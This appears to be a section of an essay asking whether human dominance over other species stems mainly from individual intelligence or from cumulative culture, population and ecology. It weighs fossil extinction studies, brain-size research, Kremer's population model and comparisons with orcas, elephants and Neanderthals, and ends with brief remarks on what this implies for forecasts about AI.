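People learn from one another using language, memory and the ability to see what a teacher intends. These are mental abilities, which suggests that culture depends on cognition rather than competing with it as an explanation. Boyd and colleagues themselves describe an "evolved psychology" for learning from others. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, add that humans evolved from an ape that was already highly intelligent. On this reading, the cultural explanation supports premise 3 because it identifies which cognitive difference made humans dominant.

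Defenders of the cultural explanation reply that learning from others need not involve much of what people usually call intelligence. Boyd and colleagues describe experiments in which an adult opens a puzzle box using several steps, some of them plainly useless. Children copy every step. Chimpanzees tend to skip the useless ones, and so get the reward more efficiently. They look cleverer in this test, but the children's habit preserves techniques that nobody understands. In Fiji, pregnant women avoid certain fish that may contain dangerous toxins. They give quite different reasons for the taboo, but it still protects them.

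Other experiments suggest that the human advantage starts in social learning. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children were far better at learning a solution by watching someone. Human adults would easily beat chimpanzees on all the tests, but their scores wouldn't reflect their brains alone, because adults have had years of instruction, including words for numbers. Children's brains, however, are still developing, so the tests don't show that adult humans and chimpanzees would reason equally well without culture.

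*The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes that advanced human cognition is a result of selection for passing on culture. Other species have most of the relevant abilities to some degree, but human ancestors came to need them more as they relied on skilled foraging and on each other. Henrich makes a similar argument in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Once there was plenty of useful knowledge to learn, the benefits of a brain that learned well outweighed the energy it used, and better learners then added to that knowledge. He admits that it is hard to explain how this began, because a large brain is of limited use without knowledge to learn, and the knowledge requires a large brain. He suggests that life on the ground helped by freeing hominins' hands and by making them gather in larger groups for protection from predators, which let them watch one another use tools.

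But an ability can be both a consequence and a cause of culture. Birds' wings evolved through selection for flight, and birds still need them to fly. So the origin of human cognition doesn't settle whether premise 3 is true.

Whether human dominance is mainly cognitive depends on what "cognition" means. If it covers every mental trait, including a readiness to copy, then human dominance is cognitive even on the cultural explanation. If it means individual intelligence, then the premise is that people dominate because each of them can work out more alone, and Franklin's men are evidence against that. The first meaning gives less support to forecasts about AI. Language models already learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so their successors can't repeat the gain that came from starting to learn from human culture. They could still learn from it better, and one program can pass a skill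 to another as an exact copy.

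## Whether human impact grew when human brains did

If better individual brains were enough to make humans dominant, human impact should have grown as hominin brains grew and levelled off once they stopped growing. Hominins are the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. The table compares brain size with population. All the population figures except the latest come from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the early ones are little better than informed guesses.

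| Time | Typical brain (cm³) | Population (millions) | Main effects on other life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million years ago | Under 500 | Unknown | None known for certain |
| 1 million years ago | About 950 | 0.1 | Possibly fewer large carnivores in East Africa |
| 300,000 years ago | Within today's range | 1 | Hunting, with no clear wave of extinctions |
| 12,000 years ago | Within today's range | 4 | Loss of most of the largest land animals; first farms |
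| 2,000 years ago | Within today's range | 170 | Farming across much of the world |
| 1850 | Within today's range | 1,200 | Early industry |
| Today | About 1,350 | 8,300 | All the effects described in earlier sections |

Hominin brains roughly tripled in size, and nearly all of that growth was over by 300,000 years ago. The human population has since doubled about 13 times: twice before farming, eight times between the first farms and 1850, and three times after 1850. Measured by population alone, human impact hardly tracked brain growth. But a small population can have a large effect on the animals around it, so impact in the early period needs a separate test.

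### Africa before *Homo sapiens*

*Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that impact followed brain growth. The researchers used 279 fossil records of 88 carnivore species from the past four million years, including sabre-toothed cats, bears and giant otters. Only nine of the species still live in the region. The researchers analysed carnivores above and below 21 kg separately, because the larger ones depend on a few big kills, which other animals can steal.

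They then estimated how the extinction rate changed over time and tested whether it followed temperature, rainfall, water shortage, forest cover or hominin brain size. The rate stayed constant for small carnivores but rose sharply for large ones. Brain size and forest cover each predicted the rise well, and the other three did not. They could not tell from the fossils which one better explained the rise, because forests shrank as brains grew, and either one accounts statistically for 87% of the variation in the other.

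Faurby and colleagues used two further comparisons to choose between them. Across Africa today, large carnivores make up a smaller share of carnivore species where human influence is stronger. Forest cover has a small effect, which is negative by one statistical method and positive by another. Based on these figures, past changes in climate and vegetation should have left the share of large carnivores nearly constant. In North America, where forests also shrank, the share rose from 34–37% to 42–43%.

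The first comparison is weak because human influence today includes the effects of farms, roads and guns, so it is poor evidence about a hominin with a brain slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. North America is a better check, but it is only one other continent, with different carnivores.

Faurby and colleagues suggest that early hominins mostly stole carcasses, perhaps by driving predators off with thorny branches. They found no sign that the effect began only with stone tools, which date back about 3.3 million years. *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic*, a 2021 paper on early human meat-eating, accepts the link with brain size but argues, based on butchered bones, that early *Homo* hunted small and medium-sized animals rather than stealing carcasses. On either account, impact grew with brain size and needed little technology, as the intelligence explanation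 predicts.

Hominins may not explain the whole decline. *Temporal Change in Functional Richness and Evenness* (Werdelin and Lewis, 2013) reports that the number of carnivore species in eastern Africa peaked 3.6 to 3.0 million years ago, then fell partly because far fewer new species evolved. Losing carcasses to hominins could help drive a species extinct, but it is less obvious why it would stop new ones from evolving.

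In *Plio-Pleistocene decline of African megaherbivores*, Faith, Rowan and colleagues (2018) studied losses over the past seven million years among African herbivores weighing roughly a tonne or more, and reached a different conclusion. They compared the losses with milestones in human evolution, such as the first butchery about 3.4 million years ago and the appearance of *Homo erectus* about 1.9 million years ago. If hominins had caused the decline, it should have sped up after such milestones.

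Human impact on Africa's giant herbivores did not grow when hominin brains did. The herbivores' decline began about 4.6 million years ago, when the only known hominin was *Ardipithecus*, which had a small brain and no stone tools, and at best hunted small prey as chimpanzees do. Arizona State University's *Human ancestors not to blame for extinctions of early giant African mammals* (2018) reports that the extinction rate did not change significantly as hominins with larger brains and better tools appeared. It attributes the decline to falling carbon dioxide, which favoured tropical grasses over trees, because many of the lost herbivores ate leaves from trees and shrubs.

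Both findings could be right, because hominins that could take a carcass from a sabre-toothed cat could not necessarily kill an elephant. The ecologist Chris Johnson, quoted in Cosmos' *Ancient African extinctions*, found the herbivore study convincing but thought carnivores were a better place to look for early human impact. Faurby and colleagues also doubt that the cats starved as the giant herbivores disappeared, because chemical traces in the cats' fossils suggest they ate medium-sized prey.

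Faith, Rowan and colleagues (2020), in *The uncertain case for human-driven extinctions prior to Homo sapiens*, reject the carnivore case as well. They say it rests on poor data analysis and ignores long-term environmental change, and they find no compelling evidence that earlier hominins reduced the diversity of African animals. Dominguez-Rodrigo, Baquedano and colleagues (2026), in *Earliest evidence of elephant butchery at Olduvai Gorge (Tanzania)*, describe early humans butchering elephants, but butchery alone doesn't show that humans made elephants rarer.

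The herbivore result is the firmer of the two because the decline started before any hominin could have caused it. The evidence from this period therefore gives the intelligence explanation some disputed support, but only on ecological effect. There is no sign that hominins of this period changed the planet or bred other species, and there were too few of them for their combined weight to be large.

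### The loss of the megafauna

Large animals, or megafauna (usually defined as animals over about 44 kg), then disappeared across most of the world. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived. Small animals and plants suffered few losses in the same period. The timing and severity of the extinctions varied greatly by region.

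| Region | When most losses happened | What disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Guinea | 60,000–40,000 years ago | In Australia, every land species typically weighing 50 kg or more |
| Northern Eurasia | 60,000–5,000 years ago | Mammoths, woolly rhinos, giant deer |
| The Americas | From 20,000–15,000 to 7,000–5,000 years ago | All elephant relatives, ground sloths and native horses |
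| Africa and southern Asia | Spread over a long period | A moderate number, including several elephants |
| Madagascar | About 1,000 years ago | Elephant birds |
| New Zealand | About 600 years ago | Moas |

The species that survived also became rarer. Bergman and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, used the genomes of 139 living species to estimate their past numbers. This works because a population that stays small for a long time loses genetic variety. They found declines in 91% of the species, and the declines had become widespread on every landmass by some time between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago. They estimate that the total mass of megafauna has fallen by 92–95% in the past 50,000 years.

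Svenning and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that climate, the obvious alternative to hunting, explains the extinctions, even though the last ice age peaked and ended during this period. Earlier ice ages were at least as severe but did not cause disproportionate losses of large animals. Elephants and their relatives lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, through many changes of climate, and disappeared only in about the last 10,000 years. Most of the lost species lived in temperate or tropical places, and losses were heavy in regions with fairly stable climates, such as California.

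Ancient sediment gives more precise dates for some declines. Certain fungi grow on the dung of large herbivores, and their spores become scarce in lake sediments when the animals do. In eastern North America, the spores declined about 14,000 to 13,000 years ago, before the sharp cold spell that some researchers blame for the losses. At an Australian site, they declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was fairly stable. American mastodons do not seem to have been short of food either. Their tusks show that they matured younger during their last thousand years, whereas hungry animals usually mature later.

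Hunting explains why large animals suffered most, because they breed slowly and many had no predators as adults. A net loss of only 1% a year would leave fewer than one animal in 20,000 after a thousand years. Such a slow decline also answers the objection that people and megafauna lived side by side for too long, about 10,000 years in South America, for hunting to be the cause. Svenning and colleagues think the losses usually took millennia, and they reject the older "blitzkrieg" theory, in which hunters spread across a continent and wiped out its large animals almost at once.

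Researchers have not agreed on what caused the late Quaternary megafauna extinctions. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviewed 360 papers and found that 82 mainly blamed humans, 82 mainly blamed climate and 71 blamed both. Most of the rest named no main cause. Papers in ecology journals favoured humans over climate by about two to one, and those in ice-age geology journals did the reverse. *Destructive by nature*, a 2025 essay, cites two recent large studies with opposite conclusions. The one that blames humans was led by Rhys Lemoine, who also worked on the review by Svenning and colleagues. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, a 2026 review, still describes the roles of climate and people as debated.

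Counting papers is a poor guide here because many cover a single species or region. Global studies overwhelmingly favour humans as the cause, as do almost all studies of islands. Climate could well explain why one population of mammoths declined, but the end of the ice age can't explain why New Zealand lost its moas 600 years ago. The human explanation fits the overall pattern better, though Australia still has no confirmed sites where people killed megafauna.

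If hunting was the main cause of the extinctions, a very small population had an enormous effect. Four million people averaging 50 kg weigh 200,000 tonnes. Estimates collected in *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* put the mass of large herbivores before the extinctions at 200 to 800 million tonnes, at least a thousand times as much. People with spears and fire were already dominant by ecological effect relative to their mass, though their total mass was insignificant. They had some control over individual animals, since they could kill a mammoth, but they presumably did not intend to drive mammoths extinct.

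The extinctions do not closely follow brain growth, because they began some 250,000 years after brains reached their modern size. Svenning and colleagues think the delay reflects population density and culture, since earlier humans could also hunt very large animals but were too thinly spread and had less advanced techniques. *On the ecological impact of prehistoric hunter-gatherers in Europe* uses a computer model that suggests a similar contrast. Neanderthals in the warm period about 125,000 years ago could have reduced megafauna's plant consumption in Europe by up to 39%, compared with up to 82% for hunter-gatherers soon after the last ice age. These were two different human species, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of culture.

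Islands show a similar delay. According to the American Museum of Natural History, the first global study of early human arrivals on islands found mostly weak evidence, or none, that hominins before modern *Homo sapiens* caused many extinctions there. Ross MacPhee, a curator at the museum who worked on the study, attributes island extinctions to later practices of modern humans, such as overhunting.

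Losses also depended on geography. They were lightest in Africa and southern Asia, where animals had lived with hominins longest, and heaviest where *H. sapiens* was the first hominin to arrive. Hunters with the same brains could have done far more damage where they were newcomers, as newly arrived species often do. The evidence from this period therefore favours an explanation that combines culture and ecology, with intelligence as a condition for both.

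### Farming with the same brains

Farming began about 12,000 years ago in the Middle East. People in China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and several other places started farming independently over the next several thousand years. A new mutation for cleverness is unlikely to explain this. People in the Americas had been separated from those in the Middle East for thousands of years, so a gene that arose in either place could hardly have reached the other in time.

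A change that happened everywhere at once is a better explanation. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming was impossible during the last ice age. The climate swung too sharply for people to rely on crops, and the air held too little carbon dioxide for plants to grow well. Both conditions improved as the ice age ended.

A good climate was not enough to start farming. People with modern-sized brains were alive during the warm period about 125,000 years ago, which lasted more than ten thousand years, but there is no evidence that anyone farmed. They may have lacked the knowledge of plants, the tools or the population size that their descendants had 12,000 years ago. Their brains may also have differed in ways other than size.

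Farming changed the ranking on three of the four measures. The population grew about 300-fold between the first farms and 1850, so total human mass grew by about as much. People cleared forests for fields, which increased their ecological effect and began to alter the land surface on a large scale. In addition to killing animals, they began to control which ones bred.

Livestock partly replaced the animals that hunters had removed. One set of estimates in *Underrated past herbivore densities* puts the mass of large herbivores at 800 million tonnes before the extinctions, 280 million just before industrialisation, and 950 million today. The paper argues that the pre-industrial figure is too low. An unusually detailed Spanish survey from about 1750 implies 10.7 tonnes of livestock per square kilometre of grazed land, close to what many wild grasslands support. If other regions were similar,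 farmers had restored much of the lost mass before industrialisation.

Farmers did not have to be cleverer than hunters to do any of this, because they could build on inherited knowledge. If dominance is measured by mass and control, the evidence from this period favours the view that cumulative culture, helped by a warmer and steadier climate, increased it.

### The rise since 1850

The growth in human impact since 1850 is the hardest to explain by changes in the brain. About seven generations have passed, far too few for natural selection to have transformed human intelligence, and nobody has found another biological change that could account for the growth. Yet the population has grown almost sevenfold, and people use about 20 times as much energy as they did in 1850, when most of it came from wood. About 95% of the rise in carbon dioxide since 1750 has happened since 1850, and the total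 mass of people and livestock has risen sharply.

Average scores on intelligence tests did rise during the twentieth century, by about three points a decade in many countries. This rise, called the Flynn effect, was too fast to be genetic. Researchers usually credit better schooling, nutrition and health, along with more practice at abstract problems. The rise can't have started the industrial era, which was well under way before scores began to climb. Most of the proposed causes are also products of industry and accumulated knowledge.

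Humans changed the planet mainly in this period. Fossil fuels had been in the ground for hundreds of millions of years, and people in 1700 were intelligent enough to use an engine but did not have a good one. Human control also grew, as people eradicated smallpox and rinderpest. Cumulative culture best explains these gains, though having coal and oil available was also a large piece of ecological luck.

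### The dispute over shrinking brains

Brains may even have become smaller while human power grew. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed 985 fossil and modern skulls in 2021 and found that brain size began to increase faster about 2.1 million and 1.5 million years ago, then began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in large societies could rely on knowledge stored in the group, so individuals no longer needed brains that used so much energy. They compared this to ant colonies, which divide up work and make decisions collectively.

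Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski disputed in 2022 that human brains shrank about 3,000 years ago. More than half of the skulls in the data came from the last hundred years or so, leaving few to date a change that old. They reanalysed the data using samples better suited to the question, found no decline then, and concluded that brain size had been remarkably stable for 300,000 years. DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that several other lines of evidence show that brains have shrunk since the end of the ice age, though the date and cause need more work.

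Older estimates of the decline in brain size are often around 10%. Even if they are right, people did not necessarily become less intelligent, because bodies also became smaller in many places, and brain size is only weakly related to test scores among living people. Whether brains shrank or stayed the same size matters little for the timeline, because either way they did not grow while the population rose from about 50 million to more than eight billion.

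### Whether the delay is really long

Defenders of the chimpanzee-to-human argument can reply that 300,000 years is only about 5% of the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split, and that the 12,000 years since farming began are only 0.2%. On that scale, humans came to dominate the planet almost immediately after their brains grew.

They can also question whether brains stopped changing. Simon Neubauer and colleagues reported in 2018 that *H. sapiens* already had modern-sized brains 300,000 years ago, but that its skull became as round as today's only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The megafauna extinctions began at roughly the same time. The evidence is uncertain because a rounder skull may reflect changes in the face rather than in thinking. The change also came too early to explain farming or industry.

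A stronger reply is that a brain can cross a threshold long before the results become visible. Kremer's model shows how. He assumed that every person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, that everybody can use the invention, and that better technology allows more people to live. More people then produce more inventions, which support still more people. In its simplest form:

growth in population per year = k × population²

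Here k is a constant that reflects how inventive people are. Because population appears squared, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If a population of one million needs 100,000 years to reach two million, the next doubling takes 50,000 years, and the thirteenth, from about four to eight billion, takes only 24. All thirteen doublings take about 200,000 years, and the first takes half of that time, even though people's brains stay the same throughout.

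Kremer found that population growth rates rose roughly in line with population for most of history, although ice ages and epidemics interrupted growth, and the rate has fallen since the 1960s as people chose to have fewer children. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the ice age. By about 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology and denser populations, with Eurasia and Africa ahead of the Americas, and the Americas ahead of Australia. This fits his model, though the regions also differed in their plants, animals and climates. In Kremer's model, as in Henrich's, the number of people who share knowledge matters as much as each person's ability.

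The threshold reply shows that a change in brains could have been decisive even if its effects came much later. The reply is harder to reconcile with the claim that better brains were enough by themselves. Even at the 1% growth per generation in the earlier example, one million people would have become eight billion in about 23,000 years, not 300,000. In Kremer's model, the power comes from accumulated inventions, so brains matter because they make that accumulation possible.

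A threshold can explain a delay of almost any length, so anyone who relies on one to defend the cognitive explanation can no longer cite the timing of human dominance as evidence that intelligence caused it.

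## What other clever animals and extinct humans show

The chimpanzee-to-human argument relies on a single pair of species. If intelligence generally brings dominance, the cleverer species should tend to dominate in other pairs too. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks for this pattern and doesn't find it. Chimpanzees are probably cleverer than the leopards they share forests with, but they don't dominate the leopards, which often kill them. The author, who writes as a non-expert, knew of no rule that the cleverest animal in an area controls the others or wipes out those that threaten it.

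Field studies support the example. According to *First report of a leopard (Panthera pardus)–bonobo (Pan paniscus) encounter*, researchers have blamed leopards for almost 40% of adult deaths in some chimpanzee populations. Chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast respond to the danger by moving in smaller parties with a larger share of males. Chimpanzees sometimes attack leopards too. In the 1980s, a group at Mahale in Tanzania pulled a leopard cub from its den and killed it. Although each species sometimes kills members of the other, neither controls the other's fate.

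Numbers can matter more than intelligence in fights between species. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* describes how 18 chimpanzees in Gabon met five gorillas in February 2019. The silverback, the group's adult male, charged and knocked a young female chimpanzee into the air. About nine male chimpanzees and at least one female then surrounded him, jumping on him and hitting him until he retreated, and one of the male chimpanzees seized a gorilla infant. The chimpanzees won because they attacked together, since a silverback is far stronger than any chimpanzee and nobody has shown that chimpanzees are much cleverer than gorillas.

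### Brain size and survival in new places

A few encounters prove little, so it is better to compare many species. People have released animals in places where their species had never lived and recorded which populations survived. These releases are a rough experiment because the animals had to find unfamiliar food and avoid unfamiliar predators.

In 2005, Daniel Sol and colleagues analysed more than 600 such releases of birds. Species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish a lasting population, apparently because they more often invented new ways to feed. *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) repeated the test with about 440 releases of 66 mammal species. The researchers compared each species' brain size with the size expected for its body, based on other members of its order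 (a broad group such as carnivores or primates).

About 77% of the mammal releases succeeded, and species with large brains for their body size did better. The coefficient for relative brain size was 1.94, with a standard error of 0.64, after the researchers allowed for the number of animals released and the range of habitats each species uses. For a species with a 77% chance of success, doubling brain size at the same body size would raise that chance to about 86% if the researchers used base-10 logarithms, or 93% if they used natural ones. Absolute brain mass made no detectable difference. Humans and chimpanzees have similar body weights, so the human brain is larger than the chimpanzee's both in absolute terms and relative to body size.

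*Smart Moves* found that larger-brained species of amphibians and reptiles also established themselves more often in six of seven regions of the world. In Australasia, smaller-brained species did better, perhaps because food there is too scarce to meet a large brain's energy needs. *Big-brained alien birds tend to occur climatic niche shifts* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) links large brains to birds' ability to settle in climates unlike those of their native range, again through new behaviour.

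Other tests found no advantage in having a larger brain. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* reports that John Drake found that, among 39 species of introduced fish, fertility and parental care mattered but brain size did not. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found no sign that brain size predicts which parrots breed in the wild in the United States. The only significant factor was how long ago people had introduced them. Birds that reach remote islands by themselves don't come mainly from large-brained families either. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* compared 121 families and found that pigeons and rails, which have small brains, are common colonists alongside crows and parrots.

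A small brain can also be part of a successful way of life. Large-brained birds are unusually common in places with harsh and unpredictable seasons, but *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* points out that small-brained grouse live in such places all year. Some grouse survive the winter on conifer needles, which are poor food but always available.

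These results suggest that a larger brain modestly improves an animal's chance of surviving in a new place. But surviving in a place is much easier than dominating it. A deer population that persists in New Zealand counts as surviving there, even if people decide how many deer to shoot.

Brain size is also an uncertain measure of intelligence. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review of research on self-restraint, calls the idea that it predicts cognitive ability "highly controversial". Relative brain size predicted success at solving problems across 39 carnivore species, but absolute brain volume predicted self-control in primates. *NSF Workshop Report* recommends using brain size only as a rough guide among closely related species, because distantly related species may differ in how densely their neurons are packed or how they are connected.

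### Brain size and extinction

Larger brains indirectly make mammals more vulnerable to extinction. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, studied 474 species using path analysis, which separates direct effects from indirect ones. They drew 36 diagrams of how brain size, body size, reproduction and population density might affect one another and extinction risk, then tested which fitted the data.

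In the best-fitting diagrams, large brains raise extinction risk by slowing reproduction. For a given body size, larger-brained mammals have longer pregnancies and wean their young later, so their populations recover slowly from losses. In a separate statistical model, long pregnancy and late weaning each raised the risk, with coefficients of 0.49 and 0.51. Brain size had a coefficient of 0.41, but its plausible range ran from −1.07 to 2.11, so it had no clear direct effect.

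Primates were an exception, since their larger brains went with higher extinction risk even after the researchers accounted for slow reproduction. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues contrast this with humans, whose large brains probably helped them spread to almost every continent. *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* also found that larger brains went with a higher risk from both hunting and farming.

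Large brains seem to have protected mammals from extinction in the past. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living species with 50 that disappeared between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, the period of the megafauna extinctions. The living species had brains 83% larger on average than extinct species of the same body size. The difference fell to 53% after allowing for differences between orders, and to 14% after allowing for the whole family tree. The 14% figure is the safest to rely on, because many of the small-brained extinct species, such as ground sloths and giant marsupials, belonged to groups from South America and Australia, where extinctions were especially severe.

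Fossil carnivores show a similar pattern over a much longer period. In UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, the ecologist Eric Abelson reports that, over 40 million years, doubling brain size considerably reduced the odds of extinction for most species, though it made little difference for the largest tenth. Abelson had earlier found the opposite among living mammals. According to Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*, species with relatively large brains were more likely to be endangered, and small mammals with large brains seemed to fare worst. Abelson attributes the difference to humans having changed what drives species extinct.

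In birds, the effect can depend on the threat. Species that readily try new foods or feeding techniques have a lower risk of extinction, mainly because they cope better when people destroy their habitat. Inventiveness does not seem to protect them from hunting. Learning quickly can help an animal find another source of food, but it can't easily help the animal breed faster to replace those killed by hunters.

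### Orcas, elephants and great apes

Apart from humans, the cleverest large animals are not especially numerous. About 700,000 great apes survive in the wild, fewer than the number of people in many cities, and conservationists class every species as endangered or critically endangered. Africa has roughly 415,000 elephants and Asia about 50,000. Jake Wall and colleagues estimated in 2021 that African elephants use only 17% of the land that would suit them. An elephant's brain weighs about 5 kg, more than three times as much as a human's, but people have removed elephants from most of their former range.

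Orcas come closer to dominance. At least 50,000 of them live across all the world's oceans, nothing hunts adults, and families pass on their own calls and hunting methods. Off the Farallon Islands near San Francisco, great white sharks leave when orcas arrive and often stay away for the rest of the season. But orcas do not breed or farm other species, and they could not stop people from catching dozens of them for marine parks in the 1960s and 1970s. Orcas were probably the most powerful hunters in the sea before people had ships that could kill or catch them, but even then their control over other species was much narrower than human control is now.

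### Neanderthals and other extinct humans

Extinct humans are a closer comparison with living people. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. Their brains were at least as large as those of people today, and they hunted large animals, used fire and made complex tools. Yet there were never many of them. Genetic estimates usually put the breeding population at only a few thousand, and DNA from one Neanderthal woman from Siberia shows that her parents were as closely related as half-siblings. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, several thousand years after *Homo sapiens* began to settle in Europe.

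One explanation is that *H. sapiens* had better minds. In Scientific American's *Why Is Homo sapiens the Sole Surviving Member of the Human Family?*, the palaeoanthropologist Jean-Jacques Hublin argues that several kinds of human were evolving in the same direction, but *H. sapiens* was the first to cross a threshold of cognitive ability, social complexity and reproductive success, about 50,000 years ago. The archaeologist John Shea credits advanced language. If they are right, a cognitive difference too small to show in brain volume decided which species survived, which is close to what the chimpanzee-to-human argument requires. But Hublin's threshold includes social complexity and reproductive success, so even his account doesn't credit cognition alone.

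The archaeologist Eleanor Scerri and colleagues propose that *H. sapiens* evolved in many groups across Africa, separated for thousands of years at a time by deserts and other barriers. Each group adapted to its own surroundings, and the groups exchanged genes and techniques when they met again. On this account, *H. sapiens* could draw on a larger and more varied stock of genes and techniques than Neanderthals could. This would support the cultural explanation of human dominance.

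Neanderthals may also have been too few to last. In 2019, Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations of up to 5,000 people. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest population. But inbreeding, the difficulty of finding mates in small groups, and random variation in births and deaths could together wipe out populations of every size they tested within 10,000 years, without any competition from *H. sapiens*. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed in 2017 that steady migration from Africa could have led *H. sapiens* to replace Neanderthals by chance, even if neither species had any advantage. If either explanation is right, the disappearance of Neanderthals is not evidence about intelligence.

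*Homo sapiens* absorbed part of the Neanderthal population by interbreeding. About 2% of Eurasians' DNA comes from Neanderthals. Scientific American describes 15 Neanderthal sequences that are now common, of which about half affect immunity and the rest affect skin. Some of what helped *H. sapiens* settle in new places may therefore have come from the Neanderthals it replaced.

These accounts are compatible with one another. Small differences in reproduction compound, so a very small advantage of any kind would have been enough. If one of two equal populations had 2% more surviving offspring per generation, it would outnumber the other by more than 50 to 1 after about 5,000 years. The advantage could come from better planning, warmer clothes or resistance to a disease, and the bones would look much the same whichever it was.

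In 2024, Laura van Holstein and Robert Foley looked for signs of competition across the whole hominin family. In most vertebrates, according to the University of Cambridge, new species appear while there are unfilled niches. Once those niches fill, fewer new species appear and more die out. Van Holstein used about 385 dated fossil finds to estimate when 17 hominin species began and ended, allowing for the likelihood that the earliest and latest members left no known fossils. Early hominins followed the usual pattern, but in *Homo* new species appeared faster as the number of species rose.

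Van Holstein suggests that technology caused this reversal. A group with fire, stone tools or new hunting methods can take up a new way of life without first evolving a new body. She thinks competition with *H. sapiens*, the most flexible species, may have contributed to the extinction of the others. The pattern depends on how researchers divide fossils into species, and they disagree about several members of *Homo*. It also doesn't show whether better brains or better techniques made *H. sapiens* more flexible.

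Small-brained humans survived alongside large-brained ones for a long time. *Homo naledi*, whose brain was not much larger than a chimpanzee's, lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago, when *H. sapiens* was already living elsewhere on the continent. *Homo floresiensis*, with a similarly small brain, lasted on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago. Early *H. sapiens* did not look likely to outlast the other human species. At the beginning, "it looks like anyone's game", the archaeologist Michael Petraglia told Scientific American.

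### Why one case is not enough

The forum post concludes that the human lead reflects a qualitative divide rather than a general rule that cleverer animals win. That divide could be explained in two ways. Intelligence may bring dominance once it passes a certain level, which only humans have done. Or it may bring dominance only when combined with other things, such as hands, fire, large populations and culture.

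| Species | Brain (kg) | Grasping limb | Uses fire | Learned traditions | Population | Controls many kinds of species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orcas | 5–6 | None | No | Yes | At least 50,000 | No |
| Elephants | 5 | Trunk | No | Yes | About 465,000 | No |
| Chimpanzees | 0.4 | Hands | No | Yes | About 250,000 | No |
| Neanderthals | 1.5 | Hands | Yes | Yes | Probably tens of thousands at most | No |
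| *H. sapiens* 100,000 years ago | 1.4 | Hands | Yes | Yes | Perhaps 1–3 million | No |
| *H. sapiens* today | 1.35 | Hands | Yes | Yes, with vast accumulated knowledge | 8.3 billion | Yes |

The table shows that a large brain, hands and fire were not enough to make Neanderthals dominant, or *H. sapiens* 100,000 years ago. But both readings fit the table. On the threshold reading, Neanderthals may have fallen just short, and early *H. sapiens* may have passed the threshold but needed time. On the combination reading, both may have lacked the population size and accumulated knowledge needed for dominance.

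Living humans differ from all other living species in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which differences explain their dominance. Suppose there are five differences, each found only in humans. They form 31 combinations, counting each difference alone, and all of them fit the fact that only humans dominate. A second dominant species that lacked one of the five differences would rule out the 16 combinations that include the missing one. Without such a species, more observations of humans rule out none of them.

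Commenters on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* place the threshold differently. One puts it at the ability to make better weapons than other animals have, another at shelter and food storage, and a third at the ability to organise in groups too large for everyone to know one another. The first commenter adds that the benefits of a human-level brain wouldn't outweigh its drawbacks in a world where animals had much stronger natural weapons and there was no metal for guns. If so, the threshold depends on the surroundings, and the two readings are not entirely separate. According to another comment, elephants and orcas pass on culture but may not have the right bodies to discover fire and farming.

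A species as intelligent as humans but without hands or fire could help us choose between the readings. The threshold reading would gain support if that species controlled many others, and the combination reading would gain support if it lived much as dolphins do. We can't tell whether orcas are such a species, because no test of intelligence places orcas and humans on the same scale. It would be circular to conclude that orcas are below the threshold because they don't dominate. A species with hands, fire, large populations and accumulated knowledge, but whose individuals were no better at solving problems than chimpanzees, would be an equally useful test.

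Such a species is unlikely to appear on Earth while humans dominate it. The first species to gain wide control would probably take the land and food that a second would need, and our species may already have taken them from other human species. So the lack of a second case is not evidence that dominance requires something unique to humans.

Machines could provide better evidence because developers can change one thing at a time. Developers could compare a more capable system with a less capable one while giving both the same tools, information and number of copies. This would measure how much the extra ability adds under those conditions, but not what intelligence achieves without culture, since both systems would have learned from human writing.
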